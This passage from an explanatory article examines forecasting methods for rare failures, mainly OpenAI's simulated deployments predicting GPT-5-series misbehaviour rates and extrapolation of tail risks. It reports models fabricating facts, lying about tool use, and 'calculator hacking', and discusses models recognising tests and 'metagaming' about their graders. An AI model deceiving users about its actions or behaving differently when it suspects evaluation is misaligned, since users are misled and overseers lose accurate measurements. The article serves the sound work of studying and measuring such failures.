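A small invented example shows the effect on a forecast. Some users like low-quality posts, and a certain share of their reshares are low quality. Nobody else reshares such posts, and everyone is equally active. The low-quality share of all reshares is therefore the product of these two inputs, and the data put it at 20 percent. Five accounts wrote half of the low-quality posts that people reshare. After a ban, each user replaces the lost reshares according to the same habits as before, so

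fall in low-quality share = ½ × low-quality share × (1 − low-quality share of these users' reshares)

Let each of the three variances be 1 squared percentage point, so that I = d²/3.

| Users who like low-quality posts | Low-quality share of their reshares | Low-quality share of all reshares | I | Forecast fall after the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 20.0% | 0 | 5.0 points |
| 24% | 80% | 19.2% | 0.2 | 1.9 points |
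| 30% | 60% | 18.0% | 1.3 | 3.6 points |
| 75% | 30% | 22.5% | 2.1 | 7.9 points |
| 50% | 60% | 30.0% | 33.3 | discarded |

An optimiser would return the first row and a forecast of 5.0 points. If chance moves the result by up to one point either way, repeated runs would give a range of 4 to 6. History matching keeps four rows, which widens the range to 0.9–8.9.

Averaging the inputs of the four kept rows produces a setting that history matching would discard. The averages are 42.25 and 55 percent, which give a low-quality share of 23.2 percent and an I of 3.5. Zhong and Yang (2026), in *Amortized Optimization for Calibrating Stochastic Social Simulators*, describe the same problem in programs that learn to predict a simulation's inputs from its outputs. If different inputs lead to similar outputs, the program may average the inputs into a setting that fits none of the data.

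McCulloch and colleagues describe a case in which the best fit was wrong even though the model was right. They generated artificial data with Sugarscape, a simple simulation of agents searching for sugar, and set the agents' maximum range of vision to 6. Their method gave the highest probability to a setting with a range of 7, and only slightly less to the true value. An optimiser might have returned only the 7.

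Keeping more settings takes more computation. For a simulation of territorial birds with two unknown inputs, an evolutionary algorithm found a good fit in 290 runs. History matching took 420, history matching followed by approximate Bayesian computation took 3,185, and approximate Bayesian computation alone took more than 11,000. Modellers with slow simulations can use a surrogate, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Agent Based Models* (Kimpton, Challenor and Salter, 2024) demonstrates for a model of sheep and wolves.

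The resulting intervals can still be too narrow. In 91 tests with artificial bird data, the 95 percent intervals from the combined method contained the true value 90 percent of the time for one input and 93 percent for the other. The model was correct in these tests because it had generated the data. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) explains that Bayesian calibration can be much too confident when the model is wrong, because it searches for the best inputs to rules that did not produce the data.

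### Using measured effects of moderation

In the invented example, observing what people did after a real ban would separate the first four rows, whereas more data on the low-quality share before the ban would do little to separate them. Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues (2026) take the first approach in *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation*, using studies of real platforms, including Twitter, Facebook and Reddit, to set the effects of moderation in their simulation.

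In the simulation, a warning makes a user's later posts 10 percent less harmful on average. Removing a post reduces the harmfulness and the number of the user's later posts by 20 percent each. Demoting a post cuts its contribution to the platform by 75 percent but does not change the user's behaviour, and a ban ends the user's activity.

The simulation's input is a parameter that governs how likely each user is to post, so a measured effect such as a 20 percent fall in posting can't be entered directly. Tessa and colleagues therefore tried many average changes to the parameter, simulated each across the whole population, and chose the one that produced a 20 percent fall. Simulated users respond differently from one another, and a few become worse after moderation, as some real users do.

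They used the simulation to compare moderation strategies on a score that penalises departures from target levels of harm, activity and engagement, so lower is better. Two strategies that adjust to the state of the whole platform scored 0.061 and 0.080, and the best of the simpler strategies scored 0.315. The 95 percent intervals were narrow, but they came from ten runs that all used the same measured effects. The sensitivity analyses varied the targets, the weights and how far ahead the strategies planned, but not the measured effects. The original studies have their own margins of error, so it would have been natural to also draw the effect of a warning from a range around 10 percent. This might matter because the two best strategies plan with the same average effects that the simulation applies.

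The simulation also leaves out interactions between users, so nobody can compensate for a banned account by resharing someone else's posts. The Twitter simulation includes this compensation but, unlike this one, has no measured effects. A platform needs both to forecast the result of bans, and could get them by recording what a banned account's followers share in the weeks after the ban.

### Probabilities at several levels of severity

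An average fall in low-quality content may also be the wrong result to report if the platform mainly worries about the worst cases. Goyal, Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Causal*, propose running each simulated conversation with and without an intervention and reporting two probabilities at several thresholds of severity. Their example is a bot that replies to the first uncivil message in a thread. Let p₁ be the share of threads that escalate without the bot and p₀ the share that escalate with it. Then

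probability of necessity = 1 − p₀/p₁

probability of sufficiency = 1 − (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)

The cause in these formulas is the absence of the bot. Of the threads that escalated without the bot, the probability of necessity is the share that would have stayed civil with it. Of the threads that stayed civil with the bot, the probability of sufficiency is the share that would have escalated without it. In the example from Goyal and colleagues, 30 percent of threads escalate to severe harassment without the bot and 8 percent with it. The other two rows of this table are invented:

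| Threshold | Without the bot | With the bot | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any insult | 60% | 45% | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Severe harassment | 30% | 8% | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| Threats of violence | 2% | 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.02 |

The bot would have prevented most of the severe cases but only a quarter of the threads with insults. A moderator asking whether a bot could have stopped a particular threat would look at the 0.95. A designer deciding whether to put the bot in every thread would look at the 0.02, because nearly all threads without threats would have had none without the bot. A single average effect would hide this difference.

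The formulas assume that the bot never makes a thread worse. If some people find it patronising and become more hostile, the formulas give only lower bounds. Researchers can look for such cases in simulation by comparing the two versions of each thread.

Estimates at the severe end also need many runs. With 1,000 threads in each condition, the 0.1 percent in the last row is a single thread. The 95 percent interval for a count of one extends to about 5.6 threads, or 0.56 percent. If that were the rate with the bot, the probability of necessity would fall from 0.95 to 0.72.

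Goyal and colleagues stress that the probabilities apply only to the simulation unless p₀ and p₁ are close to their real values. They suggest checking this by simulating interventions whose effects researchers have already measured on real platforms. Until someone does, a modeller could calculate both probabilities for every setting that history matching doesn't rule out and publish the range at each threshold.

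## OpenAI's deployment simulation: forecasts checked against production

The Twitter data include no real ban to compare with the simulated ones. OpenAI releases the models it simulates, so it can count how often they misbehave after release. Williams and colleagues did this for the GPT-5 series and published their forecasts alongside the outcomes.

### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

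1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message (the "prefix") and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions for each kind, and count how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecast.
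5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

Another language model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades only the last reply. Its instructions stay fixed, so a change in definition cannot cause a difference between forecast and outcome. But if the grader misses some kind of deception, it will miss it both before and after release, and the forecast may look accurate even though both rates are too low.

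The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 with GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven cover content OpenAI disallows, such as hate or encouragement of emotional dependence, and most of the other nine cover deceptive behaviour, such as inventing a tool's results.

OpenAI used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It left out conversations from Temporary Chats, OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the developer API, and the coding agent Codex, as well as all conversations with file attachments. The rates therefore describe ordinary chat much better than they describe other uses, such as a company's automated use of the same model.

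### Which failures become more common

Williams and colleagues first tested whether the simulation could predict if a failure would become more or less common. They compared the new model's simulated rate with the old model's simulated rate, and set the results against Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test made of real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Nine categories and three new releases gave 27 comparisons:

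| Change in the real rate | Comparisons | Simulation correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 1.5 or more | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

According to the summary at the top of The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail before launch*, the simulation was right 92 percent of the time, which is the 12 out of 13 in the first row. Even if the 13 cases were independent, the 95 percent interval would run from 64 to nearly 100 percent. For smaller changes, the simulation did about as well as a coin toss, and nobody knows before a release which changes will turn out to be large.

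In five of the 13 cases, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly and Challenging Prompts did not. Three of these cases concerned extremist content. Challenging Prompts had produced no such failures in any of the models, so it predicted no direction, which the paper counts as a miss. The simulation's correct predictions in these three cases also rested on weak evidence. Its rates per 100,000 replies went from 0.7 to 1.3, from 1.9 to 1.3 and from 0.8 to 1.3. With about 200,000 replies per simulation, each difference amounts to about one reply.

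### How common each failure becomes

The headline result for actual rates is a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale, across 20 categories and three releases. A high correlation is easy to achieve here because some failures are more than a hundred times as common as others, so any method that identifies the common ones will score well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that the rates of its predecessor, GPT-5.2, would continue. Correlation also doesn't change when every forecast is wrong by the same factor, so forecasts that were all five times too low could still score 1.

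Some of the individual forecasts for GPT-5.4 show more than the correlation does:

| Failures per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
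| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The simulation accurately forecast a threefold rise in lying about tools, which nobody could have predicted from the old model's rate. Across all 20 categories, though, the median error was a factor of about 1.5, both for the simulation and for using the old model's rates as forecasts. The simulation had five categories with errors larger than a factor of two, compared with seven for the old rates. But its worst error was a factor of 21, compared with about five for the old rates.

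All five of the simulation's large errors were underestimates. This matters more for a safety claim than the median error, because a developer relying on these forecasts would have expected too few failures in every category where the forecast was badly wrong.

### How the forecasts were scored

Before seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues registered a formal test of whether the simulation would beat the old rates. It scores each forecast with the negative log-likelihood per reply:

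loss = −[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)]

Here p is the forecast rate and q is the observed rate. The loss is smallest when p equals q. For rare failures, the difference in loss between the simulation's forecast p and the old rate b is approximately

q log(b / p) + p − b

A positive value means the simulation did worse. For calculator hacking, with rates per 100,000, the value is 35.2 × log(11.0/1.7) + 1.7 − 11.0, or about 56. For extremism it is about −1.3. The simulation's extremism forecast was 3.5 times too low, but extremism is so rare that it hardly affects the total. The score is therefore a poor measure of how well the simulation forecasts rare and severe failures.

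Three categories determined the result. Using the paper's exact values, the simulation lost 99.6 on fabricated facts and 57.0 on calculator hacking, but gained 97.4 on lying about tools. It lost about 5 on the other 17 categories combined.

The researchers computed a p-value by reversing the signs of the 20 differences in every possible combination and counting how often the average favoured the simulation at least as much as the observed average did. This happened in 66 percent of combinations, which is no evidence that the simulation beats the old rates overall.

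The paper reports that the simulation was more accurate than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose real rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. This selection favours the simulation because it includes only categories where assuming no change is wrong by at least that factor. The simulation did better in three of the nine categories that changed less.

A second registered test compared the simulation's forecasts with rates estimated from Challenging Prompts. For each category, the researchers fitted a line relating Challenging Prompts scores to real rates for three earlier models, then used it to predict the rate for GPT-5.4. For non-violent wrongdoing, the line predicted 0.7 per 100,000 and the simulation predicted 12.0, while the real rate was 11.4. A line fitted to three points is a fragile basis for a forecast, so this baseline is fairly easy to beat.

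### Corrections after the outcomes were known

The results of both tests changed as the researchers revised their work. Williams and colleagues report all three stages:

| Stage | Better than old rates | p | Better than Challenging Prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April, after release but before anyone on the team saw the outcomes | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
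| After correcting errors, with the outcomes known | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The April forecasts came from a more realistic version of the simulation. After looking at the outcomes, the team found a programming error that had made the Challenging Prompts estimates worse than they should have been. It also found that someone had copied the old rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The real rate was 322.3, so the simulation's forecast of 127.2 was closer to it than 74 but much further from it than 267.7.

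Both corrections made the simulation's results look worse, which is evidence of the researchers' honesty. The researchers also caution against treating the final p-value of 0.047 as confirmation. Still, when OpenAI decided to release the model, only the March forecasts were available, and they did not clearly beat either baseline.

### The largest miss

In calculator hacking, a model uses the browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had run a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

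Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap between the forecast and the real rate, because their intervals do not overlap. The forecast represents about three cases in roughly 200,000 conversations, or 3.5 after the researchers add half a case to every count to avoid forecasts of zero. The exact 95 percent interval for a count of three is 0.62 to 8.77, or 0.3 to 4.4 per 100,000. The real rate of 35.2 per 100,000 represents 246 cases in a sample of about 700,000, with an interval of roughly 31 to 40 per 100,000.

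The two intervals are too far apart for sampling error to explain the miss. If the simulated model's true rate of misbehavior had been 35.2 per 100,000 replies, the 200,000 replies would have contained about 70 cases on average, and the chance of seeing three or fewer would have been less than 1 in 10²⁵.

### Separating the two sources of error

To find out what went wrong, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after the release. Write r(5.4 → 5.2) for the failure rate when GPT-5.4 continues conversations that people had with GPT-5.2. This is the forecast. Write r(5.4 → 5.4) for the rate when GPT-5.4 continues conversations that people had with GPT-5.4 itself, and r(5.4) for the real rate. Then

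r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first ratio on the right is the prefix error, because both runs use the same model and simulated environment and only the conversations differ. The second ratio is the environment error, because both rates come from the same model and kind of conversation, but only one comes from a simulation.

Errors from the environment and the prefixes can cancel. If a failure occurs in 10 of every 100,000 real replies, an environment that doubles the rate and prefixes that halve it will together produce a forecast of exactly 10. An accurate forecast is therefore not enough to show that the simulation is realistic.

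If the simulated environment had been perfect, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. So the prefixes can explain at most that much of the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking, which leaves a factor of at least 8 for the environment. The researchers suspect the main cause was running the model through different software from the real product, and they have since fixed this. That is encouraging because software is easier to fix than the behaviour of future users, but measuring how much the fix helped will require another comparison with real use.

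The small prefix error also comes from favourable conditions. The models belonged to one series and followed each other within about seven months. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the same stability when a model gains substantially new abilities or tools, because users would then start asking for things that don't appear in old conversations.

In the median category, failure rates varied more from week to week within each earlier deployment than from one model to the next. Changing the model made the larger difference only in the most variable categories. OpenAI also updated its system prompts (standing instructions to the model) during these periods, so users were not the only cause of the weekly variation.

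This means the real rate changes over time. The researchers measured GPT-5.4 from the 7th to the 21st day after its release, and the same forecast might have been more or less accurate over a different two weeks. A rate claim should therefore give the dates it covers. The variation is also a reason to take prefixes from the most recent weeks, although the team used a longer period for its forecasts.

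### Whether the model can recognise the simulation

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it does with real users. Using old conversations should make the model less likely to recognise one. To check this, the study had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each conversation and judge whether it was a test. It also used monitors to search the model's written reasoning for remarks about an alignment test or for "metagaming", reasoning about how someone will oversee or grade the model.

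| | Real use | Simulation | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 100% | 99 to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2 to 26.8% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.08% | 62 to 76% | 0.8 to 29% |

The simulation is clearly much closer to real use than the ordinary tests are, but it isn't quite identical. With more than 200,000 conversations in each group, the gap between 5.4 and 5.1 percent is over four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. One commenter on the forum post by Williams and colleagues suggests that tool errors prompt models to mention being tested, and that this explains why such remarks are rarer in the simulation.

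The 26.8 percent is also an average of widely varying results, pooled from 15 sets of tests for scheming. The model mentioned being tested 43.7 percent of the time in one set, which supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 samples, and never mentioned it in eight of the others.

These results come from GPT-5.2 continuing its own conversations, which is the easiest case. They also don't establish that the failure rates are right, because the detector relied largely on obvious signs such as exam-style questions, and a conversation can look natural even when the browser tool behind it works differently from the real one.

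### What an audit that finds nothing can rule out

The registered claim was that no new kind of misalignment would reach about 3 in 100,000 replies in real use after the release. The team audited about 700,000 conversations during that period. The 3 in 100,000 limit follows from the number of cases the audit is supposed to need.

Williams and colleagues assume that the audit will notice any new behaviour that appears at least ten times, and that at most ten new kinds of behaviour exist. A behaviour with a true rate of 2.86 in 100,000 would appear 20 times on average in 700,000 conversations, with a 0.5 percent chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The chance of missing any new behaviour this common is therefore at most 10 × 0.5 percent = 5 percent.

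The audit found nothing new, so the claim holds if its assumptions do. The first assumption is the weakest. The only evidence for it is a retrospective test on a simulation of GPT-5.1, which showed that the audit would have found calculator hacking before that model's release. But calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study, so finding it is little evidence that the audit would notice a behaviour that occurs ten times in 700,000.

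The limit would rise to about 10 in 100,000 if the audit needed 50 appearances instead of ten, or if it covered only 200,000 conversations, roughly the number OpenAI had for simulating GPT-5.4 before its release. A developer making such a claim before launch should therefore use this weaker limit.

OpenAI has since made a similar point about its newer tests. In the change log of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it warns that seeing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

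### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't sample OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats from 2023 and 2024. Volunteers got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new replies to 100,000 of these chats.

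Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. They were right about which of two models would have the lower failure rate 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for the misalignment categories from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

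Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, studied five OpenAI models and found that 95 percent of WildChat forecasts were within a factor of 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate. A forecast of 10 failures per 100,000 replies would therefore have a range of about 1 to 110. That range is wide, but it can still separate a common failure from a very rare one.

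Sheahan and Carroll put the errors for six categories connected with using tools or carrying out longer tasks at about 37 times those of the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all misalignment categories, so the two figures were probably calculated differently. Larger errors in these six categories make sense, though, because about two thirds of the WildChat sample had no more than two user messages, and 3 percent consisted only of a greeting.

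Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging the replies and free to flag any behaviour as misaligned. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented conversations, and the two rankings agreed almost perfectly. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that WildChat may pick up a general tendency that also shows in high-stakes situations, or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday faults such as making things up. In the second case, the agreement would be little evidence about severe failures. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models.

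### Simulated tools for coding agents

Coding agents are harder to simulate because they act on things outside the conversation. An agent may call hundreds of tools to read files, run programs and contact other services. Recreating those files, programs and services exactly may be impossible, and giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict.

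OpenAI's solution is to have another language model simulate the tools' responses. OpenAI tried this with about 120,000 sessions in which its employees had used Codex. The simulating model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, and a database of past tool responses. It also had read-only access to network services.

OpenAI tested the result by giving a judge based on GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending to the same session and asking it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated ending 11.6 percent of the time when the tool simulator had none of this help and 49.5 percent of the time when the simulator had all of it, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. This is a strong result, but GPT-5.4 also simulated the tools, so the judge may have been unable to recognize some of the simulator's mistakes.

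In a test of realism, OpenAI had GPT-5.4 replay its own coding sessions and found that the simulated failure rates were just about within the error bars of the real ones. OpenAI then used the simulation to predict that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more often than GPT-5.4 in most categories. The study does not compare that prediction with GPT-5.5's behavior after release, so it has not yet tested whether the coding simulation can forecast how a new model will behave.

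### Single numbers at launch and the range behind them

OpenAI first published the GPT-5.4 forecasts in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), its safety report for the model. The card gives each forecast for disallowed content as a single percentage of acceptable replies, without an interval. For extremism, the forecast is 99.9991 percent, or 0.9 failures per 100,000 replies. A sample of 200,000 replies would contain about two failures at that rate, far too few to justify four decimal places.

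Ten of the 11 forecasts for disallowed content were lower than the real rates in the later paper. For emotional reliance, the card showed failures falling from 16.2 to 9.6 per 100,000, but the paper's real rates rose from 12.6 to 32.1. The comparison is rough, because the card and the paper also give different rates for the old model. But OpenAI had expected the real rates to be lower than its forecasts, because the product has further safeguards that the simulation leaves out.

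The card describes the forecasts as a pilot and a check for very large increases, and it lists several reasons they might be wrong. But a reader could not tell from "99.9904 percent" that the real number of failures might be three times as high.

The research paper adds error bars of one standard error to its charts, though its tables give forecasts as single numbers. The bars cover only random variation from sampling conversations. For calculator hacking, the bar would run from about 0.9 to 2.6 per 100,000, far below 35.2.

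A range based on past errors would be more realistic. For GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the real rate was between 0.67 and 21 times the forecast, or between 0.69 and 3.5 times without the highest and lowest. OpenAI could therefore report a new forecast of 10 failures per 100,000 as "10, with a range of 7 to 35 based on 18 of our last 20 forecasts". The sampling interval for the same forecast would be about 6 to 15 with 200,000 replies. OpenAI would need to update the wider range after each new model, because it comes from a single release and the 20 categories may share the same errors. It would also have to report the 21-fold miss that the range leaves out.

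OpenAI used the method again before releasing GPT-5.5, having the new model continue recent GPT-5.4 conversations. The GPT-5.5 system card also covers the replayed coding sessions. The WildChat results are not an independent replication, because Sheahan and Carroll, who produced them, both worked on the original study. Other researchers can repeat the simulation with public chats, but only OpenAI can compare the forecasts with its own users' conversations.

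## Estimating failures too rare to appear in the test

A simulated deployment may contain no examples of a failure that will occur many times after release. Suppose a model fails in one of every 10 million conversations and its developer tests it on 1 million. The chance that the test contains at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000, or about 9.5 percent, so about nine times out of ten the developer would see no failures. If people then have a billion conversations with the released model, about 100 of them will go wrong.

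### What a test without failures can rule out

A test with no failures still limits how common the failure can be, by the same reasoning as the 59-run rule for quantiles. If the true rate is p, the chance of n conversations in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the rate at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

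The logarithms are natural, and the last step works because log(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. A million conversations without a failure therefore give a limit of 3 in a million, which still allows 3,000 failures in a billion conversations. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10 million, the developer would need 30 million conversations without a failure.

The 3/n rule assumes that the grader recognises every failure. OpenAI did not assume this about its audit, which is largely why its limit of about 3 in 100,000 was roughly seven times 3/n.

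The conversations must also be independent. Suppose the million test conversations come from 10,000 users with 100 conversations each, and the model fails in every conversation with certain users, perhaps because of the language they write in. The test then amounts to only 10,000 trials, so the limit rises from 3 in a million to 3 in 10,000.

Finally, the inputs must stay the same after release, because the test puts no limit on how often new kinds of request cause failures.

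### Extrapolating from the riskiest inputs

Language model outputs are partly random, so a query that got a harmless answer in the test may have had a 1 percent chance of getting a harmful one. A count of failures leaves out this chance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates it for every test query and calls it the query's elicitation probability. The paper then uses the highest values in a small test to forecast the highest value in a much larger deployment.

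First, they convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and can take any value, so a forecast score always converts back into a valid probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)). Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The method assumes that among the highest scores,

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The researchers estimate a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n then gives the score that one query in n exceeds:

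ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

(In the paper, this formula has the sign of b reversed.) Since a is negative, each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds the same amount to the highest expected score.

For example, suppose the worst query in 100 scores −2 and the worst in 1,000 scores −1.5. Each factor of ten adds 0.5, and a billion is six factors of ten above 1,000, so the line puts the worst query in a billion at −1.5 + 6 × 0.5 = 1.5. These scores correspond to a 0.06 percent chance of causing a failure for the worst query in 100, 1.1 percent for the worst in 1,000, and 80 percent for the worst in a billion.

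The forecast is very sensitive to the test scores. If the worst query in 1,000 had scored −1.8 instead of −1.5, its failure probability would have been 0.24 percent, and the forecast for a billion queries would have fallen from 80 to 16 percent.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three families, and one of these, the Gumbel family, leads to a straight line like this one. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores belong to it, partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training. The analogy makes the assumption plausible, but only a comparison with larger samples can show whether it holds for a given model and failure.

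### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main test, Jones and colleagues chose 19 pieces of dangerous chemical or biological information and had a language model write 100,000 queries about each. For each query, they calculated the elicitation probability, the chance that the tested model would answer with one particular sentence, which can be done without generating any answers. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries, and compared the forecasts with the actual maximum.

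The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, and 72 percent of them were within a factor of ten of the true value. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3,000. An alternative method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was off by a factor of about 250.

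The direction of the errors matters for safety. Risk forecasts from the line were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for those from the bell curve. In a separate experiment, Jones and colleagues found that the line's forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and that this error grew as they extrapolated further.

The method did better on multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying oneself elsewhere, where the inputs were 100,000 sets of standing instructions for an AI assistant. Its forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve. The advantage was smaller when no test input had yet made the misaligned answer the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs the forecast. In those cases, the average error was 14 points for the method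 and 18 for the bell curve.

The worst query is also only part of the risk. If each of n queries gets one answer, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63 percent. Forecasts of this total risk based on 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

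Jones and colleagues tested the method on deployments up to a thousand times as large as the test. They argue that forecasts for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. That seems optimistic, since going from 1,000 queries to a billion is twice as far on that plot as the longest extrapolation they tested. They also published no intervals around their forecasts, and drew the test and deployment queries from the same source.

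### Importance sampling

Extrapolation needs the elicitation probability of each test query, and estimating a small one by generating answers is expensive. If a query gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, there is a 95 percent chance that 500 attempts will produce none. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, instead take the answers from a modified version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, and then correct for the modification. This is called importance sampling. The estimate from k answers x₁ to x_k is

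estimated risk = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability that the original model gives answer x, and q(x) is the probability that the modified model gives it. In a simple case, the original model gives harmful answers once in 10,000 attempts and the modified model gives the same answers once in five. Each harmful answer then counts as 0.0001/0.2 = 1/2,000. Among 500 answers from the modified model, about 100 are harmful, so the estimate is about (100/2,000)/500 = 1 in 10,000, which matches the original model's rate.

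The modified model must be able to give every harmful answer that the original can, or the estimate will be too low. Even then, the estimate may be badly wrong if the modified model gives some of those answers very rarely. Suppose half of the original model's harmful answers are of a kind that the modified model gives only once in 100,000 attempts. A sample of 500 will contain none of them 99.5 percent of the time, and the estimate will be about half the true value. In the other 0.5 percent of cases, one such answer will raise the estimate to about 100 times the true value. The estimates are right on average, but nearly every developer who uses the method once will get an estimate that is too low, with an interval that does not account for the missing half. To reduce this risk, Angell and colleagues search for a modified model that gives harmful answers often but otherwise stays close to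 the original.

They tested the method on five models with publicly available weights, using 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. The method's estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers per request, but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. With 500 answers, it could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

The comparison is weak evidence about much rarer answers. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give a 95 percent interval of about 4.8 to 18 in 10,000. The comparison also left out requests for which the ordinary sample contained no harmful answers. Some published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, and an ordinary sample of 10,000 answers is too small to confirm or refute them.

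### Repeated questions and reworded ones

The 10,000 ordinary answers per request also show how misleading a single answer can be. This table gives the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer:

| Model | One answer per request | 10,000 answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

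The first two models tie when the tester samples one answer per request, but Qwen2.5-7B looks somewhat safer at 10,000 answers per request. Even a comparison between models can therefore depend on how many answers the tester samples.

The judge was another language model, and its mistakes matter more as the number of answers grows. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then with 10,000 answers per request, 63 percent of requests would get at least one false alarm. The figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that false alarms were rarer than this, at least for that model. A developer who reports failure rates near 1 in 10,000 still needs to know the judge's error rate at that level, and measuring it takes a lot of human checking.

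Rewording a request often changed the risk far more than any sampling error. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 versions of each request without trying to get round the tested models' safeguards. When Phi-4 was asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, its estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about 1 in a million for the original request and 19 percent for the riskiest rewording. Choosing the riskiest of 25 versions produces an extreme case by design, but ordinary sampling confirmed the pattern. With 100 answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11 percent of the original requests and 61 percent of the riskiest rewordings.

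A very precise estimate for one wording is therefore of little use for forecasting what happens when millions of people ask in their own words. Angell and colleagues combined the estimates for many wordings to calculate how likely it is that at least one of n new queries has a failure probability above a threshold τ:

1 − (share of test queries at or below τ)ⁿ

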